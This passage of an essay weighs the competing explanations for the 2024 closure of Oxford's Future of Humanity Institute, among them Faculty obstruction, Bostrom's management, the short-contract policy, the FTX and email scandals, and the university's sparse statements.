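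The two explanations fit together as a sequence of events. FHI grew from a handful of people to about 40, and every appointment and grant made more work for a Faculty with limited administrative capacity. FHI hadn't built a relationship with the Faculty that might have made it more patient. Then the freeze came, and because staff were on short contracts, FHI steadily lost them.

FHI also had few allies by then. Sandberg credits the Oxford Martin School with breaking down barriers between Oxford's faculties, but it stopped funding FHI in 2015. He describes the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which shared FHI's first offices, as a natural ally, but FHI remained close to it only until moving to new offices in 2021. He doesn't connect either change with the closure, though both probably left FHI more dependent on the Faculty's goodwill.

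The explanations do have different implications for who was to blame. If the Faculty would have frozen any institute that grew so large, better diplomacy wouldn't have saved FHI. If FHI had given the Faculty good grounds to think it unmanageable, the freeze looks more like a precaution than an attempt to suffocate it. The most serious gap in the final report is the Faculty's reason for the freeze, because knowing it would help to settle this question.

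Sandberg also doesn't mention the late 2022 collapse of FTX, the crypto exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major longtermist donor. He leaves out Oxford's suspension of Bostrom for part of 2023 while it investigated his 1996 email, Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation in 2021, and the staff's attempts to find FHI another home. FTX's collapse and Bostrom's suspension came too late to explain a freeze that began in 2020, but they could have influenced the decision in late 2023 not to renew contracts.

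In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg offers a gentler explanation. He compares Oxford to a coral reef of old institutions built on top of one another, with nooks where fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole. It had to either expose itself to predators or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours. The comparison connects the two halves of his account better than the final report does, because an organisation that grows has to change its relations with its surroundings as well as its internal structure. But it also makes the closure sound like a natural process, even though somebody in Oxford imposed a hiring freeze.

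### How to start another FHI

Sandberg ends with advice for anyone who wants to found a similar institute. He would start from the important questions and keep both the research and the administration focused on them. He values lasting funding with few restrictions on topic more than a large sum. He recommends tolerating eccentrics, holding few planning meetings and hiring operations staff who are curious about the research. He also advises founders to avoid strict demands for credentials and to find friendly people who can translate between the institute and its host.

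Some of this is hard to reconcile with his list of failures. He tells founders to shield researchers from university bureaucracy without ignoring institutional politics, but doesn't say who should handle the politics. He also says FHI deliberately played down organisational politics, credentials and mainstream acceptance. Much of what he thinks made the research good also made FHI difficult for the university to host.

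Sandberg quotes an unnamed member who doubts that any set of steps could recreate FHI. In this member's view, FHI depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and an administrator who copied its structure would be like a cargo cult, reproducing the form without whatever made it work.

The report's most disputed advice is to hire people on short renewable contracts. Sandberg argues that a university can hardly ever fire anyone, so FHI could only take a chance on unusual candidates if their contracts would run out. He adds that short contracts favoured people who loved the work over "careerists".

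The philosopher Richard Chappell objected to that last point in the forum discussion of Sandberg's report. He accepted that short contracts can be useful for trying out untested junior researchers. But he said that mid-career academics, especially those with families, will rarely give up a tenured post for a temporary one, and he didn't think this made them careerists. Another commenter, ClimateDoc, argued that such contracts probably cause a lot of mental health problems and put off people who can't cope with wondering whether they will need a new career in two years. ClimateDoc suggested that if the purpose is to get around a university's rules on dismissal, it may be better to set up outside a university and offer reasonable job security.

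The low rate of extensions doesn't settle the dispute, because it could mean that FHI was choosy, that money ran short, or that some posts, such as the two-year research scholarships, were never meant to last. Willingness to accept a short contract is a poor test of devotion, since it depends partly on whether a person can take the risk. The policy must also have worsened a problem FHI complained about. Oxford's rules made it hard to appoint senior people from other disciplines, and a two-year contract would deter those people in particular.

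Sandberg says that FHI's successes came from staying with neglected topics for a long time, which takes stability. Bostrom, Ord, Drexler and Sandberg each spent more than a decade at the institute. Short contracts seem sensible for junior researchers but much less so for the people expected to sustain a research programme. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg concedes that short contracts were "not great career-wise" and "really bit us once we could not hire", though he still thinks they kept opportunists away.

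Sandberg writes more calmly about the closure in the same post than in the final report. He thinks FHI closed too early, but he is glad that it never became an organisation that exists only to keep itself going. He passes on a friend's suggestion that every organisation should close after 20 years and start again only if people still need it. He worries that FHI's shared picture of the world needed more challenge, so he hopes for many similar institutes with different views. Each could develop its own ideas in depth and criticise the others, and the loss of one would do less harm to the field. He is no longer sure they belong in universities, where he thinks incentives often favour the wrong kind of research. The Stockholm institute where he planned to do more of his own work is not part of a university.

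## Do other accounts of the closure agree with the report?

Five news outlets gave explanations of the closure that agree with Sandberg's, but all of them were passing on what FHI people had said or written, so their agreement doesn't count as independent support. The *Oxford Times* and the student newspaper *Cherwell* both quoted his phrase "gradual suffocation", and The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised his account of the blocked hiring and fundraising. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quoted the closing statement in which FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty. Bostrom's phrase "death by bureaucracy" appeared in the *Guardian* and in GHLL's copy of the *Guardian* report, *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024).

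Ough (2025) gives a much fuller account in a chapter of *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, having told most of the story in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk* the year before. He interviewed former staff, read one resignation letter and sent the university detailed questions, which it answered with a general statement. Chris Timpson, who became the Faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment. *Asterisk* discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder, and Bostrom hosts the chapter on his own website. Ough still includes plenty that is unflattering to Bostrom, but his description of what the Faculty wanted relies mostly on what FHI staff thought it wanted.

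### Obstruction by the Faculty

Carrick Flynn, the administrator who dealt with the 308 emails, puts the case against the university most bluntly. In the forum discussion of Sandberg's report, he wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it", after a years-long struggle. He compared managing relations with the Faculty to being caught between two belt grinders. His three and a half years of first-hand experience put him in a good position to see how hard it was to get anything done. His testimony is weaker evidence of the university's intent, because he doesn't say who ordered the freeze or why.

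The former staff members Ough interviewed for his essay were more certain about intent, and all of them believed that the freezes on hiring and fundraising were meant to throttle FHI's work. Bostrom described new rules and procedures "instituted to throw sand into the gears", and told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. One former member wondered whether other academics were jealous. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same building as FHI's last offices, suspected personal grudges. These are guesses about motive by people who weren't party to the Faculty's decisions.

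Several staff told Ough that relations got worse when Timpson arrived in 2018. FHI also received its £13.3m grant and took on its first research scholars that year, so the Faculty would have had far more FHI paperwork whoever was in charge. By 2019, FHI's staff expected trouble. At a brainstorming session on existential risks to the institute itself, many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. The conflict was therefore serious before the pandemic gave Oxford a reason to restrict hiring generally.

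Bostrom also has an explanation that requires no malice. He told Ough that the Faculty was used to hiring somebody to teach ancient philosophy and then hiring a replacement 40 years later. FHI wanted to change its research agenda whenever a more important question turned up, which might well alarm a department used to such slow change.

Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023 and led its COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave, gives the clearest example of the harm caused by friction with the university. He wanted to expand the project to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to spend it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

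FHI staff told Ough that people died because of delays like this. They may be right, though it depends on whether governments would have acted on the forecasts. Kulveit blamed a mismatch between how fast a pandemic moves and how fast universities process grants, and worried that the same thing would happen with other risks FHI studied. His story supports Sandberg's complaint about slow procedures, but he doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately blocking the project.

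### Mismanagement by FHI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former manager, dealt with the Faculty for four years. In the same forum discussion, he wrote that Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in handling the relationship was probably the biggest single cause of the outcome. He took the phrase from the question he was answering. He also wrote that the breakdown "was not one-sided", at least in his time, and he thinks he temporarily repaired some of it. He thinks FHI could have fixed its administrative problems early on but instead praised its staff for working absurd hours.

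Ó hÉigeartaigh says Oxford's bureaucracy behaved very badly at times, but he doesn't think it was much worse than one should expect from a very old institution with more than 10,000 employees. In his view, Bostrom chose to put FHI there and benefited from Oxford's reputation, especially at the start, so he should have learned to work within its constraints or taken FHI elsewhere. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that by the end the relationship was like a failing marriage, in which each side took everything the other did in the worst possible way.

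Ó hÉigeartaigh left well before the freeze, so he knows first-hand how the relationship first went wrong, but not why Oxford acted in 2020. Flynn said he would divide the blame differently, but he urged readers to give weight to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view and credited him with helping to keep FHI alive.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that Bostrom had been right to accept the conflict. He thought similar institutes had given in to outside pressure and become hollow, while FHI stayed independent and kept producing important ideas for longer than any comparable organisation he could name. Habryka partly conceded after Ó hÉigeartaigh objected and after private conversations with other people from FHI. He still believed the university had done unreasonable things, but he agreed that FHI's lack of empathy and practicality had harmed both sides, and that people should be wary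 of a "purely one-sided" history.

I would expect a defence like Habryka's to work for disputes over what to study or whom to hire.

FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, which left the Faculty paying the monthly charges. The university also criticised FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. None of these lapses protected anyone's intellectual freedom, but a three-year freeze would be far out of proportion to them, so Oxford presumably had other reasons.

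Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built up the Research Scholars Programme, raised more serious problems when he resigned in August 2021. He sent his resignation letter to Bostrom, FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read it, calls the tone gentle. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put too little effort into communicating with staff, and prioritised his own research over relations with the university, which had hurt the institute. A former employee recalls a letter that month in which a senior colleague, evidently Cotton-Barratt, blamed an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty" for FHI's inability to hire or raise funds.

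The letter can't have caused the freeze, which was already more than six months old. But it may have prolonged the freeze, because someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed it to the Faculty. Bostrom called the letter well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and thought it set FHI back administratively by about a year. The letter is in one way better evidence than most of the other testimony, because Cotton-Barratt wrote it while he still hoped FHI would improve, not to explain the closure afterwards.

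Others describe Bostrom in similar terms. By all the accounts Ough heard, he spent little time on relations with the Faculty. He worked from the afternoon into the small hours, and Tanya Singh, at times his executive assistant, knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. Carla Cremer, the former research scholar who is also critical of FHI's work, told Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and overrode signs that something was wrong. She considers stubbornness a good quality in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute that has to deal with university politics.

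FHI also bypassed the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to argue for greater autonomy to the vice-chancellor. This didn't help either, and staff told Ough that it was badly received. Having a donor lobby the head of the university was a risky way to win over a department that FHI still depended on for every appointment.

### A poor fit

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". This difference grew as FHI attracted funding with fewer obligations and hired more people who weren't philosophers. An academic from another department had the impression that the Faculty's philosophers didn't think highly of FHI.

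Ough also writes that FHI had become larger than the body that housed it. If this refers to headcount, it is doubtful even at FHI's peak, since Oxford has one of the largest philosophy departments in the world.

One forum commenter asked why FHI needed to manage its relationship with Oxford at all, when it was bringing the university money and prestige. Cotton-Barratt answered that FHI had in effect borrowed prestige from Oxford and would return more than it had borrowed in the longer run. If he is right, the Faculty had to bear the administrative burden immediately, while much of the benefit would come later and go to the university as a whole.

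The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) belonged to the same Faculty as FHI and also worked on longtermism. According to its *History of GPI*, the institute began in 2018 and used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how people can do the most good. It shared a funder with FHI, Open Philanthropy, which recommended two grants to GPI worth £2,395,000. A former FHI employee wrote before the closure that GPI was still hiring long after FHI had to stop. The Faculty evidently didn't object to longtermism or to Open Philanthropy's money strongly enough to freeze every institute associated with them.

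GPI looked much more like an ordinary academic department. Its researchers published in journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and it held 20 academic workshops. Economists from its training programme went on to universities including Stanford and MIT. Ough calls it "less zany than FHI, and more academically legible". It may also have had fewer difficulties with funding, because Open Philanthropy's grants went partly through the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity outside the university.

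In his 2025 chapter, Ough cited GPI as an institute that had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy. GPI closed at the end of July that year. It gave no reason on its website, writing only that a community of researchers would continue much of the work. The comparison still shows that an institute with similar interests could hire in the Faculty while FHI couldn't, but no longer that such an institute could last there. GPI lasted seven years, far fewer than FHI's nineteen.

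Oxford remained interested in the subject. Within four months of closing FHI, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that the university designed the lab to replace FHI, with entirely new staff and more respect for classical philosophy.

One commenter in the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday* sympathised with Oxford for a different reason, saying that FHI had blurred the line between research and activism, for example by proposing a national institute for biological security. Another commenter pointed out that social scientists routinely recommend public policies, many of them far more controversial. That seems right, and a university is unlikely to be ashamed of a proposal for a biosecurity institute during a pandemic.

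### The scandals

Two events in quick succession damaged FHI's reputation. In the summer of 2022, many people in its building, including FHI staff, were travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried and his allies were planning to give large sums to longtermist causes. Toby Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed late that year, and his fraud hurt the reputation of effective altruism and everyone close to it. Ough writes that "one can imagine the disgruntlement" among the Faculty's philosophers, but he reports no evidence that FTX affected their decisions.

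The second blow was an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it, he said he liked stating things in a blunt and even repugnant way, provided they were correct. His example was a sentence calling black people less intelligent than white people, which he said he thought was true. He used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear it. Bostrom says he apologised within 24 hours.

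On 9 January 2023, after learning that Émile Torres was likely to publish the email, Bostrom released it himself with a new apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter. Bostrom repudiated the email as "disgusting" and wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare was deeply unfair and could lead to differences in cognitive ability. He did not say whether genes also contributed to differences between groups, saying only that it wasn't his area of expertise. Torres and other critics took the apology as further evidence against him. Some FHI staff also disapproved of it, and one former member called it "insensitive".

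The university suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated. In August 2023 a university representative told him, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted that his apology was sincere. He then returned to his duties.

Both scandals happened about two years into the freeze. A commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday* was consulted during a review of FHI's position at Oxford, before the email surfaced, and described relations as "already highly dysfunctional". A former employee says a formal review took place in early 2022 but never heard the outcome.

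Bostrom told Ough that he had asked the university whether the email played any part in the decision to close FHI, and that the university said it hadn't. According to Ough, Oxford hasn't contradicted this. But the denial is second-hand, and the university would have had good reasons not to cite the email, since it had just cleared Bostrom over it.

Even if the denial is true, the suspension probably harmed FHI. The university barred Bostrom from contacting his colleagues or doing any FHI work. When staff asked about the institute's future, they were told it was a matter for the director, who was Bostrom. FHI therefore spent months of its last full year without anyone who could negotiate for it.

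### The failed rescue and the university's reasons

FHI's senior staff considered several ways to save it. Bostrom could have kept leading research while a chief executive took over management, which would have addressed much of Cotton-Barratt's criticism. They also discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university altogether, or moving to the Faculty of Physics. None of these plans went ahead. Staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford, although GovAI had already left and done well. Some suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, but Ough gives no evidence for this beyond their suspicion.

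Somebody close to Bostrom may have been preparing to work outside Oxford before the final decision. A commenter in the discussion of Sandberg's report found that a company, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, had been registered in August 2023 with a former colleague as its director. By the time FHI closed, Bostrom's website listed him as the company's principal researcher. Bostrom told Ough that the closure was a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to "let us bleed out".

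Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to take back his computer. At a pub gathering that staff called FHI's wake, Ord said that the closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes for it.

The university explains little in its public statements. In one, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous obtained, it says that it had "taken the difficult decision" to close FHI and thanks the institute's researchers. In the other, which it gave to Ough, it says that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and closed FHI after doing so. In both, it praises FHI's contribution and expects researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Neither statement makes clear whether the Faculty or someone higher up initiated the closure.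 As for the freeze, Sandberg says the Faculty imposed it, while Ough says the university did.

Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This fits Sandberg's remark about the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring, but it would have been more convincing when FHI was at its largest than after most of its staff had left. However, FHI had also lost its administrative staff. When Singh left in June 2022, the Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. Keeping even a small FHI going would have meant more work for the Faculty, or permission for FHI to hire someone to do that work.
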